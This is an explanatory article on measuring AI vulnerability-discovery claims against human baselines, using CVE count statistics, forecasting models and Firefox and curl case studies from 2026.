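# Human vulnerability discovery rates as baselines for AI bug-finding claims

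## What a discovery rate measures and what a baseline is for

A vulnerability discovery rate is the number of security flaws that searchers find in a program per unit of time. A baseline is an estimate of the rate to expect without a new search method. Comparing the two became important in 2025 and 2026, when AI developers started reporting large numbers of vulnerabilities. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), compares this claim and many others with public vulnerability records. Such a count can show that the flaws exist, but not whether people were already finding flaws in the same code at a similar pace, or whether a competent person with the same budget would have found these ones too.

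### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is any mistake that makes a program misbehave. "Vulnerability" is a narrower term, usually defined by the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means an attacker can use them to read data, change data or stop the product working. A bug with no security impact should not count, however serious it is.

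People disagree about which bugs count as vulnerabilities. In November 2026, the maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program and library used in phones, cars and servers, received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service. They accepted five and classed 36 as "just bugs", according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post on daniel.haxx.se by the project's lead developer. Most of the 36 were real mistakes that the maintainers did not think an attacker could exploit. A confirmed finding is a reported flaw that the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer accepts as a real vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues use the same test to judge an AI system's reports.

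### One flaw from report to record

The history of one curl flaw, CVE-2026-10536, shows the usual steps. The flaw is a use-after-free, meaning the library keeps using memory it has already released. The project's advisory, *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), credits Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research, who reported the flaw on 20 May 2026. The advisory gives no discovery date.

The next step was triage, in which maintainers decide whether a report describes something real, whether it is a vulnerability, and how severe it is. Curl's maintainers rate severity as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and they rated this flaw Low because it affects only applications that use a deprecated and very rarely used feature. Many other organisations score severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

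Curl is also a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign identifiers. Lutra Security's copy of the CVE record, *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), shows that the project reserved the identifier on 1 June. Another developer, Stefan Eissing, wrote the fix, which removed the feature and shipped with the advisory on 24 June. The CVE record, the public entry that other databases and security tools use, followed on 3 July. Such gaps between advisory and record are familiar enough that the CVE Program invites people to report identifiers that are "Reserved But Public".

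Rogers is an outside researcher, and outsiders are only some of the people who look for vulnerabilities. Vendors have their own security teams, who can search code before release and fix what they find without telling anyone. Bounty hunters work through bug bounties, schemes in which organisations pay outsiders for valid reports. Academics test new search techniques on real programs and report what they find. Much of the work runs unattended, using static analysers, which examine code without running it, and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that crash it.

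These groups overlap. Aisle makes an AI analysis tool that curl's maintainers also use, and the entry for *CURL-CVE-2026-10536* in another database, OSV, lists Rogers as the finder without indicating whether he or a model spotted the flaw. So it is often hard to sort past finds into human and AI finds, even when the credits are filled in.

Attackers also look for flaws, and they have good reason to keep what they find secret. *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has publicly released a patch. Researchers often use the word more loosely, for any flaw that the vendor did not yet know about. AI developers who announce "zero-days" usually mean this looser sense, which does not require that anyone has exploited the flaw.

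### Three questions behind one number

Suppose a developer announces that its AI found 12 vulnerabilities in some library. People could want to know quite different things about that number.

The background rate is the baseline for judging whether 12 vulnerabilities is more than usual for this code. It is the number of confirmed vulnerabilities that searchers found in the codebase per unit of time before the AI search began. This baseline is the easiest to get because many projects publish their history. A jump above it shows that something changed, but the cause could be either the new tool or somebody paying for a thorough search.

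A security team choosing between an AI system and another consultant wants to know whether 12 is more than others would find with the same effort. The library's history is not much help, since perhaps nobody ever spent that much effort on it before. The team needs a matched-effort baseline, which is what people or other tools find in the same code with comparable time, money and access. Such baselines are much rarer than historical ones because somebody has to run the comparison on purpose and pay for it.

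The best evidence of whether these 12 flaws would have stayed hidden is rediscovery, which occurs when a second searcher finds the same vulnerability without knowing of the first find. Counts are not enough, because two searchers might each find 12 flaws and have none in common. If others soon find the same flaws, the AI search brought the fixes forward by a few weeks. If years pass without anyone else reporting them, the search exposed flaws that would otherwise have remained in the code, either unknown or known only to people who had not disclosed them.

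A claim can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, almost any competent search of a library that nobody had examined before will find vulnerabilities far faster than the library's background rate.

All three questions depend on a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what searchers would have found in the same code and period without the AI system under test. The arithmetic below makes this estimate in the crudest way, by carrying the background rate forward and assuming that nothing else would have changed.

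### Rate ratio and excess discoveries

Say that searchers confirmed b vulnerabilities over a baseline period of length T, and then k vulnerabilities over an AI search period of length t. The expected number for the AI period is b × t / T. Two measures follow:

rate ratio = (k / t) ÷ (b / T)

excess discoveries = k − (b × t / T)

The rate ratio gives the observed rate as a multiple of the expected rate, and the excess gives the number of finds beyond the expected number. k and b have to cover the same finders. If b includes everyone and k includes only the AI system, the comparison misses any drop in human finds caused by the AI finding those vulnerabilities first.

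In an invented example, the maintainers of an image library confirmed 12 vulnerabilities in the year before the AI search, or one a month. From January to March, with the AI system running alongside the usual searchers, they confirmed another 12. At the earlier rate, the expected number was three, so the rate ratio is 4 and the excess is 9. The table shows the same calculation for other counts that might appear in a press release, with each item dated by the day it was reported.

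| Unit | Year before | Expected in 3 months | Observed in 3 months | Rate ratio | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 60 | 15 | 90 | 6 | 75 |
| Real bugs of any kind | 36 | 9 | 45 | 5 | 36 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 12 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| CVE records | 12 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Confirmed and rated High or Critical | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same three months can thus show a sixfold surge or no surge. The CVE row is low because the maintainers in this invented example put seven related flaws into a single roll-up record. Real issuers have some discretion in how they group flaws. The CVE Program tells them to assign separate identifiers to flaws that developers can fix independently, and a single identifier when they are unsure.

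The result also depends on which date the count uses. If the library's maintainers shipped only six fixes by the end of March, a count by date of fix gives a ratio of 2. If they published no CVE records until an April release, a count by publication date gives zero for the quarter and a jump in the next one. The curl flaw above is a real example of a similar shift. It belongs to the second quarter of 2026 by its report date or fix date, but to the third by the date of its CVE record. The year in an identifier is only a rough guide, since issuers may use the year of disclosure, publication or reservation.

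The severity row depends on who assigns the rating. Curl's maintainers rated their flaw Low, but Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) lists it as Critical, at 9.8 out of 10, in *CVE-2026-10536* (2026). A count of "High and Critical" vulnerabilities would include the flaw under the second rating but not the first. This can be a problem for large studies. Lbath and colleagues, for example, count a record as High or Critical if its CVSS score is 7 or more. When the issuer gives no score, as is always the case with curl's maintainers, the study uses outside scores.

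The rate ratio also depends on the time window. Suppose ten of the 12 vulnerabilities in the invented library came in January, when the AI scan ran, and one each in February and March. The rate ratio is 10 for January alone and 4 for the quarter. If the rest of the year continues at one a month, the total for the year is 21 against an expected 12, and the ratio falls to 1.75. The excess is 9 in all three cases, so it is worth reporting alongside the ratio.

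But the later months might bring only three finds, instead of the nine expected at one a month, because the AI system had already found flaws that people would have reached by autumn. The year would then end at 15, with an excess of 3, and six of the nine extra finds would merely have come early. Counting finds only until the end of the scan would miss this.

Small counts also vary by chance. If finds arrived independently at an average of three a quarter, about one quarter in twelve would bring six or more without any new tool, though twelve would be very unlikely. Real finds come in clumps, however, because one audit or new technique can turn up several related flaws, so a project with few finds can have an unusually high quarter more often than this calculation suggests.

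### Search effort and the supply of bugs

A background rate looks like a property of the code. It is at least as much a property of the people looking at it. Roughly:

findings per year = search effort per year × findings per unit of effort

Search effort means the people, hours, computing and money that go into looking, including searches that find nothing. The yield per unit of effort depends on the searchers' skill, how many vulnerabilities the code still contains and how hard they are to find. Published histories usually give only the discovery rate.

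Two hypothetical libraries each had one confirmed vulnerability last year. Specialists spent 2,000 hours searching one and 20 hours searching the other. An AI system then finds 15 vulnerabilities in each, 15 times the human count in both cases. In the lightly searched library, specialists might have found as many with about 300 more hours of ordinary work, if they kept finding one per 20 hours. In the well-searched library, 15 more would take them 30,000 hours at the old rate, and probably longer, because the easy flaws would run out along the way. Only the result in the well-searched library is much evidence of unusual ability, and the counts alone don't show this.

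Curl is an extreme example of a low discovery rate with an innocent explanation. Its maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 so that they could rest. According to daniel.haxx.se, they received none apart from one private email, which the lead developer ignored. A chart of reports per month would show zero for that July, though the closure had not removed any bugs from curl.

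A good tool can also look weak because few easy bugs are left to find. When somebody ran Mythos on curl in May 2026, it led to fewer fixes than the AI tools the project had used earlier. daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) calls this natural, because the first tools "had many more and easier bugs to find". The same post concludes that Mythos is not notably better than its predecessors. The lower number of fixes is weak evidence for that, since the tools did not start from the same code. Researchers still disagree about whether searching generally depletes the supply of bugs, and new code keeps adding more.

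A project can also change its standards. Curl's maintainers have been making the criteria for a Low rating stricter, so reports that would once have become confirmed findings are now classed as ordinary bugs. That lowers the discovery rate even if effort and supply stay the same.

### Finds that never become public

Even a perfect count of public records would understate how many vulnerabilities people find. The CVE Program forbids issuers from assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities they do not intend to disclose, unless someone else has disclosed them or is expected to. A vendor's team can therefore find a flaw and fix it in the next update without creating a CVE record.

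Attackers and private holders leave even less of a record. Google's threat analysts tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). These counts include only detected exploitation, and Google warns that they may change as past incidents come to light. Among the exploits the analysts could attribute, commercial surveillance vendors accounted for more than state espionage groups for the first time, TechInformed reported. Exploiting a zero-day requires knowing about the flaw before a patch exists, and a company that relies on such access has a commercial reason to keep the flaw secret.

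A background rate from public records is therefore a lower bound on the rate at which people were finding flaws. If an AI system reports a flaw that no database contains, the flaw was new to the public and usually to the vendor, but someone else may have been exploiting it for years.

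## Counts of published vulnerabilities over time

Most arguments about an AI-driven surge start from public CVE records because no other series covers software as a whole over many years, although these records leave out whatever finders keep private. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records published from January to October 2026, about 2.3 times the 39,638 published in the same months of 2025. This increase doesn't establish that searchers found 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities, because the number of records also depends on who issues them, how issuers group flaws, and when they publish.

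### Why counts change when discovery does not

Christey and Martin's *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) is the classic warning about such counts. Both men maintained large vulnerability databases, and they described four biases. Selection bias arises when a researcher chooses a program and a type of flaw to look for, and when a database monitors only some sources of reports. Publication bias covers which findings the researcher publishes and which the database lists. Abstraction bias is their own term for differences in how databases split or group flaws, so ten vulnerabilities may get one identifier in one database and ten in another. Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and scoring. For instance, a vague report often gets the score for the worst possible impact.

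One person can visibly change the number of vulnerabilities published. In August 2008, a researcher with a crude but effective method for finding symlink flaws, which let an attacker redirect a program to the wrong file, caused a spike that stood out in ten years of records. Christey and Martin also mention a prominent finder of flaws in industrial control systems who stopped publishing details because secrecy gave his new business an advantage. He continued to find flaws, but they would no longer have appeared in the count.

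New issuers can have much larger effects, because they often assign identifiers to flaws that would previously have had none. More than 500 organisations now assign identifiers, and the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) lists 23 new ones in its May issue alone. The biggest example is the Linux kernel project, which became an issuer in February 2024. Its developers think almost any kernel bug might help an attacker, so they assign identifiers to a large share of ordinary fixes. Any series that runs through 2024 therefore contains a step that was not caused by better searching. The project published 804 records in the first four months of 2025, according to vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026).

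The number of records from existing issuers also changes from year to year. Gamblin found that GitHub, the code-hosting platform, published 785 records from January to April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. GitHub had enlarged its team and was giving CVE identifiers to old advisories that had never had one. These records carry a 2026 publication date even when someone found the flaw years before. Over the same periods, VulnCheck, a security company that assigns identifiers to flaws no other issuer has claimed, rose from 26 records to 837. Patchstack, which issues records in bulk for WordPress website plugins, fell from 3,219 to 1,828. Fewer people may have been searching plugins, or reports may have gone to other issuers, but the count alone doesn't show which.

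Counts over short periods are unreliable because vulnerability records are published in batches. On 25 March 2026 issuers published 619 records, compared with a daily average of about 170, and 451 of them came from Patchstack, the Linux kernel and Apple. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one day a month. Roll-ups, which group several bugs into one record, also lower the count. A project's count therefore changes when it starts or stops using them, as Mozilla has done with Firefox, even if its code stays the same.

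Counts for past months can also change. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts High and Critical vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations. It first put the highest monthly count before April 2026 at about 440, then revised it to about 490 because people had since scored and amended records. Sources also differ on the same month, even long afterwards. For January 2026, Gamblin counts 4,283 records, Lbath and colleagues count 4,302, and Google's threat analysts count 5,045 "disclosures" (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Joining one series to another could therefore create a false jump of 17%.

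### Building an expected count

An expected count is an estimate of how many records would have appeared if earlier patterns had continued. The calculation starts with a fixed set of issuers. The table uses the eight for which Gamblin gives figures: GitHub, VulnCheck, VulDB (a vulnerability database), Linux, Chrome, Mozilla, Patchstack and MITRE, which runs the CVE list.

| Issuers included | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Change |
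|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 8,201 | 11,931 | +45% |
| All except GitHub and VulnCheck | 7,390 | 6,781 | −8% |
| Only Linux, Chrome and Mozilla | 929 | 1,450 | +56% |

Whether the count rose or fell depends on which issuers are included. Including the same issuers in both years is not enough to make the counts comparable, because GitHub was an issuer in both but changed its policy. Linux, Chrome and Mozilla are the best basis here, since they issue records for their own code and none of them was working through a backlog of old advisories on GitHub's scale. An analyst should set a rule for which issuers to include before looking at the counts, because dropping issuers afterwards can produce almost any answer.

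Next comes the trend, because counts were growing long before 2026. Growth in these series is closer to a steady percentage than to a steady number, so it makes sense to fit a line to the logarithm of the monthly count:

log(expected count in month t) = a + b × t

Here a sets the starting level and b the growth rate, and the analyst can add a term for each calendar month if some months regularly have higher counts. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of security teams that forecasts CVE totals, allows for a structural change in CVE publishing in 2017 and 2018, so a line fitted from 2010 onwards would mix data from before and after that change. Holding some data back to test the model also helps. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Predicting Monthly CVE Disclosure Trends for 2024* trains its model on 2018 to 2022 and tests it on 2023 before forecasting 2024.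 It leaves out records that issuers have since rejected.

The third step is to measure the scatter around the trend. The simplest model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events arrive independently and in which the variance equals the mean. CVE records arrive in batches, so the model fails badly. Gamblin gives an average of 1,085 records a week for January to April 2026, with a standard deviation of 346. A Poisson model would put the standard deviation at √1,085, or about 33. The actual variance is about 110 times the mean, and the rise between January and April explains only about a fifth of it. A common remedy is the negative binomial model, in which the variance grows faster than the mean:

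variance = μ + α × μ²

μ is the expected count and α measures the extra scatter. For Gamblin's weeks α is about 0.1.

The last step is to turn the scatter into a prediction interval, the range in which a new count should fall with a stated probability. Under the Poisson model, 95% of weeks should bring between about 1,020 and 1,150 records. Using the observed standard deviation instead widens the range to roughly 410 to 1,760. The busiest week brought 1,608 records, which would be almost impossible under the Poisson model but is well within the wider range. Anyone using the Poisson range would have reported a surge in any week with a large plugin batch.

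A forecast for a whole year needs an even wider margin of error. The estimates of a and b are uncertain, and a small error in the growth rate compounds. A policy change at a big issuer also raises the count in every later month, so the monthly errors add up instead of partly cancelling, as independent errors would.

A rough calculation for 2026 uses a single growth rate. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives roughly 40,000 records for 2024 and 48,185 for 2025, an increase of about 20%. Raising the 39,638 records from January to October 2025 by 20% gives an expected 47,600 for the same months of 2026, so the rate ratio is 1.9 and the excess is about 42,000. With no allowance for growth, the ratio would be 2.3 and the excess about 50,000. With 30% growth, the excess would still be about 38,000. All of these estimates include GitHub's old advisories because none holds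 issuers fixed.

### How the forecasts for 2026 fared

FIRST's forecast for 2026, published on 11 February, had a median of 59,427 CVE records and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The limits are about half and double the median. Computer Weekly reported that FIRST had widened the upper side of its intervals after the 2025 total of 49,972 reached the upper limit of that year's forecast on 31 December.

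By the end of April, Gamblin judged that the February forecast had already failed, with 20,293 records against an expected 13,873, or 46% more than expected. But he gives FIRST's forecast for the year as 43,757, far below the median of 59,427 that FIRST announced. Scaling his monthly pattern up to that median raises the expected number for January to April to about 18,800 and cuts the overshoot to 8%, which would mean the forecast was fairly accurate until then.

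From the summer of 2026, CVEs were published faster than forecast. Gamblin's revised model, from early May, projected 65,632 records for the year and 5,784 for October, but Lbath and colleagues counted 16,949 that month. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that FIRST raised its own forecast to about 66,000 at mid-year. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* says the count passed that figure in September.

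Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives counts of 100,222 from VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU the next morning. If October's pace of about 550 a day continues, the CVE.ICU count will pass the top of FIRST's February interval (117,673) around 20 December and end the year near 124,000.

Gamblin had warned that his projection assumed the spring's publishing pattern would continue, and it did not. FIRST's February interval, which looked too wide to be useful at the time, came closer than either revised total. Its model gave a 5% chance of a count above the upper limit, so even a forecaster who expected large surprises would find 2026 unusual, though much less so than under a Poisson model.

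### What rose in 2026

According to Lbath and colleagues, the monthly count nearly quadrupled between January and October. Counts rose in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest issuers, but six issuers supplied two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Earlier in the year, at least part of the growth at GitHub and VulnCheck came from cataloguing. The other four mainly publish flaws in their own products.

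The study also separates records that vendors and projects issue for their own software from those of third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes. Own-software records grew by a factor of 2.8, having never grown by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year from 2019 to 2025. Third-party records, which had been growing faster than own-software records since 2022, grew by a factor of 1.6. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained most from AI discovery so far because they always had access to their code.

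The study classes an issuer as third-party if it covers WordPress plugins or if the CVE Program doesn't list it as a Vendor, Open Source, Hosted Service or Consortium. This split is imprecise because it classifies whole organisations. A hosting company could be counted on the vendor side, along with all the records it issues for other people's projects. If GitHub was counted this way, its backlog accounts for some of the 2.8.

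Epoch AI's series avoids most of that problem because it includes GitHub only for GitHub's own products and leaves out VulnCheck and the plugin issuers. The 21 organisations it covers published about 1,550 High and Critical vulnerabilities in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July, roughly three and five times the highest month before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The rise over an ordinary month was larger. In an earlier version of the chart, June was more than 3.5 times the previous high, but that ratio fell because old records were later rescored.

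The new records were also more severe on average. The share that Lbath and colleagues class as High or Critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. A shift towards issuers that give higher severity scores could explain this rise, so they repeated the calculation holding the 2025 issuers fixed. The share then rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in the latest months. Continuing the earlier rise of four points a year would have taken it to about 50%.

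Trend Micro, by contrast, reports that the share of critical vulnerabilities roughly halved as the count grew. Both findings could be right, because Lbath and colleagues count every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or higher, while the Critical band starts at 9. Large growth in the High band would therefore raise their share and lower Trend Micro's. "More severe" here means that Medium and Low flaws make up a smaller share of the new records, though the share of Critical flaws may not have grown.

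About 43% of the 2026 records name a finder. Those from January to October name 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or organisations with no earlier credit since 2018. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. New names are a loose measure of new people, because a new company name or a new spelling also counts as a first-time finder. The number of finders grew 2.6 times while the number of records with a named finder grew 2.1 times, so the surge in credited finds came from more finders, and records per finder fell by about a fifth.

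### How much of the surge comes from AI

The timing fits an AI explanation, especially at the vendors. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos model. Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak followed in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Garrity's *The First CVE Wave* (2026), written for VulnCheck, reports that by mid-May the year-to-date count was up 563% for Chrome, 181% for VMware and 170% for Apache.

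Microsoft's monthly releases averaged about 100 vulnerabilities before June. CyberScoop reports 206 for June and 622 for July. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports 975 for September and 1,415 for October, based on counts by Cisco's Talos research unit. A backlog of old advisories at GitHub cannot explain those numbers.

But interest in finding bugs rose in the same months, partly because the announcements that gave companies new tools also gave managers a reason to pay for a search. Epoch AI itself warns that this greater interest may have caused part of the spike. Reporting habits may have changed too. If a vendor that used to fix its own finds quietly starts publishing a record for each, its count will jump even if its security team finds no more than before. Timing alone therefore can't show how much each of these causes contributed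 to the spike.

With issuers held fixed, the share of records rated High or Critical rose 11 percentage points. That share should have fallen if vendors had simply begun to publish minor flaws they used to fix silently, so the rise is decent evidence against looser reporting as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against greater human attention, because a well-funded human search could also find serious flaws, particularly in neglected old code, and bugs more than ten years old did surface more often in 2026.

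The increase is also hard to explain by greater attention without better tools. If each hour of searching yields the same number of flaws as before, vendors need 2.8 times the skilled effort to publish 2.8 times the records. It is hard to believe that expert labour nearly tripled so suddenly, because security reviewers take years to train and own-software records had never grown by more than a factor of 1.3 in any of the preceding years. Inexpensive automated tools would make that much extra searching possible. On this view, much of the new attention consisted of people running the new tools, so total counts cannot separate the effect of attention from that of the tools. Comparing firms with and without early access to the tools comes closer to doing so.

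Credits seem a more direct way to settle the question. Lbath and colleagues found 268 records credited to an AI system in 2025. From January to October 2026 they found 2,290, and in every quarter such records made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of the total. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck attributes 442 records to Anthropic up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. The 2,290 credited records are equal to only about 5% of the excess of about 42,000. For AI to account for half of the excess, about eight AI finds would have to go uncredited for every one credited.

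That is quite possible, because credits miss AI finds in several ways. More than half of the records name no finder at all. The rest usually name a person or a company, and the person may have used a model throughout, as the curl flaw from Aisle Research illustrates. A vendor that scans its own code has no outside finder to credit, and vendors produced the steepest growth. Lbath and colleagues also count records that credit the operator of an AI system, which causes a small error in the other direction because the operator's staff may have found the flaw by hand. The omissions are almost certainly much larger, so they treat their figure as a lower bound.

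However, the share of credits naming AI stayed nearly flat through 2026, while the monthly total of published vulnerabilities almost quadrupled. If AI had driven the growth and finders had kept naming their tools at the same rate, that share should have risen steeply. Either AI contributed a similar proportion of finds all year, or finders became less likely to mention it. The second seems more likely because so much of the later growth came from vendors searching their own code, but nobody has measured it.

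At the other extreme, according to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing". The number of records published from January to October exceeded the expected count by 42,000, which is 47% of all records published in that period. This puts a rough upper limit of just under half on AI's share, assuming AI caused the entire excess and none came from GitHub's backlog. AI could account for a majority of all records only if it also found many flaws that people would otherwise have reported, which is possible. Bressers's claim is more plausible if it refers only to the increase.

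Exploitation rates can help show whether AI-credited flaws are trivial. VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that were credited to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, according to CyberScoop. The rate for all vulnerabilities in the period was about the same. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2%. The follow-up was also short, since VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days and many of the AI finds came late in the half-year. The figures don't suggest that AI finds mostly harmless flaws, but they are too limited to detect a moderate difference between AI-credited flaws and others.

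Evidence is mixed on whether exploited vulnerabilities have risen in proportion to the overall surge in published ones. VulnCheck finds that the share exploited is steady at about 1.4%, so the number exploited rises with the total. Hinton reports from Talos that additions to the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities rose 37% while published records rose 105%. VulnCheck's catalogue and the government's have different entry rules, and both depend on how many flaws attackers have the time and interest to use, so neither measures how many real flaws searchers found.

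The surge also makes it harder to choose a background rate for new claims. A developer who tests a system in late 2026 and compares its finds with the 2025 rate will take credit for bugs that other people's AI tools were already finding. Using a baseline from the preceding few months avoids this and shows whether the new system adds to the tools already in use. The older baseline is still the right one for measuring how far AI search as a whole has moved beyond what people managed before.

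## Firefox, curl and OpenSSL before and after AI search

Counts from a single project avoid many of the problems with worldwide counts because roughly the same people judge reports by roughly the same rules from year to year. Firefox, curl and the encryption library OpenSSL are especially useful because people had searched all three for decades before AI tools arrived, so past neglect is less likely to explain a jump in finds. However, Anthropic and the security company Aisle picked their targets partly because the programs were famous and well tested, so the results may not carry over to ordinary software.

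### Firefox's monthly fixes

Mozilla charts the Firefox security bugs it fixes each month, from all sources and at all severities, and *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) gives the values. Mozilla fixed 258 bugs in 2025, an average of 21.5 a month, with monthly totals ranging from 17 to 31. In 2026 it fixed 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April.

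The monthly totals for 2025 were steady. Their variance is about 18, close to the mean, so the Poisson model that failed for worldwide CVE counts fits them well. The model predicts between 12 and 31 fixes in about 95% of months. February's 61 fixes were far more than chance would explain, and they came two months before the spike that made headlines.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes what changed. In February, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team sent Mozilla a first batch of bugs. Mozilla's engineers then built their own harness on top of their fuzzing systems. A harness is a program that gives a model instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. Each job asked the model to find a bug in one file and write a test case that triggered it. The harness ran the test to filter out false reports. Many virtual machines ran these jobs in parallel, and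 staff removed duplicates, judged severity and wrote fixes. The engineers started with Claude Opus 4.6 and later switched to Mythos Preview.

Mozilla breaks April's fixes down by source. It says only that the three middle groups are each roughly a third of 111.

| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
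| Pipeline with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal techniques | about 37 |
| Outside reporters | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

The rate ratio depends on which of these fixes go into it, and over what period.

| Comparison with 2025 | Fixes per month | Rate ratio | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| April alone | 423 | 19.7 | 402 |
| February to April, averaged | 187 | 8.7 | 496 over three months |
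| April without the AI pipeline | about 78 | 3.6 | about 57 |

Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) puts the April total at "nearly 20 times" the 2025 average. That figure fairly describes how much Mozilla shipped in April, but it exaggerates the speed of discovery, because Mozilla had been searching with AI since February and released a large batch of fixes together. The three-month average is better for judging how fast Mozilla fixed bugs once AI search had begun, though it mixes a small trial with a large campaign.

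Leaving out the pipeline's bugs reduces April's total to 78 fixes, a rough estimate of what the month would have looked like without Mozilla's own AI search. That is still 3.6 times the 2025 average, so something else had changed too. Mozilla says outside reports rose significantly over the preceding months, and some of the people who sent them probably used AI. The 41 outside bugs may also include three that Anthropic's team had sent earlier. Either would make 78 too high an estimate of what people would have found unaided. It could also be too low, since the pipeline may have found some bugs before Mozilla's fuzzers could, and engineers busy with the pipeline had less time for other searches.

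With 78 as the baseline, the pipeline multiplied April's fixes by 5.4. This figure is more relevant than the factor of 20 for a company deciding in mid-2026 whether to build a similar pipeline.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs High, 80 Moderate and 11 Low. It rates a bug High when ordinary browsing could trigger it and it shows symptoms such as a use-after-free. Mozilla presumes that an attacker could exploit such a bug with enough effort, but it generally doesn't build an exploit to check. Most of these bugs would not be enough to take over Firefox, because its sandbox confines the code that handles web pages.

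A reader's comment on Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) quotes an earlier Mozilla statement that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs. This doesn't make the 271 bugs less useful, but it matters for judging what people would have found without AI. Over the years, people mostly hadn't found these bugs, including one that was 20 years old and another that was 15.

### Firefox after April

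Mozilla does not appear to have published a monthly total for any later month. Its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) mentions only "hundreds" of vulnerabilities from the Mythos work. The best substitute is the list of CVE records for each release, but Mozilla groups bugs that its own staff find into roll-ups. The three roll-ups in Firefox 150 contained 154, 55 and 107 bugs.

Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061653* (2026) counts 42 vulnerabilities in the main June release. Mozilla (2026) lists 63 records for Firefox 153 in July, including three roll-ups, and 58 for Firefox 154 in August, including four. Counting each roll-up as one bug gives rate ratios of 2.9 for July and 2.7 for August against an average month of 2025. The true ratios could be many times higher, because a roll-up can contain many bugs. Small updates are no easier to count. For example, the only record for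 Firefox 152.0.4 is a roll-up (Mozilla, 2026).

The records outside the roll-ups are more informative, because Mozilla normally gives each bug from an outsider its own record. Firefox 153 had 60 of these and Firefox 154 had 54, although at least five of the 54 came from Mozilla's own people. All of April's releases together had 41 outside bugs. The rise by summer suggests that the April campaign had not used up most of what outsiders could find, although better tools and new code could have hidden some depletion. The outsiders also now included Amy Burnett of OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, who has three of the July records and five of the August ones.

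### Anthropic's "almost a fifth"

Anthropic made its own baseline comparison before the Mythos campaign. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them High, a total Anthropic describes as "almost a fifth" of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025.

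Anthropic doesn't give the number fixed in 2025, but if "almost a fifth" means between 18% and 20%, the total was between 71 and 77. Whether that total counts bugs or CVE records still needs checking. Anthropic's finds came from outside Mozilla, and Mozilla issued 22 separate CVE records for them. If the 2025 total counts records, each of Anthropic's 14 bugs counts in full, while a roll-up of several bugs found by Mozilla's staff counts once, so the comparison would overstate the AI's share.

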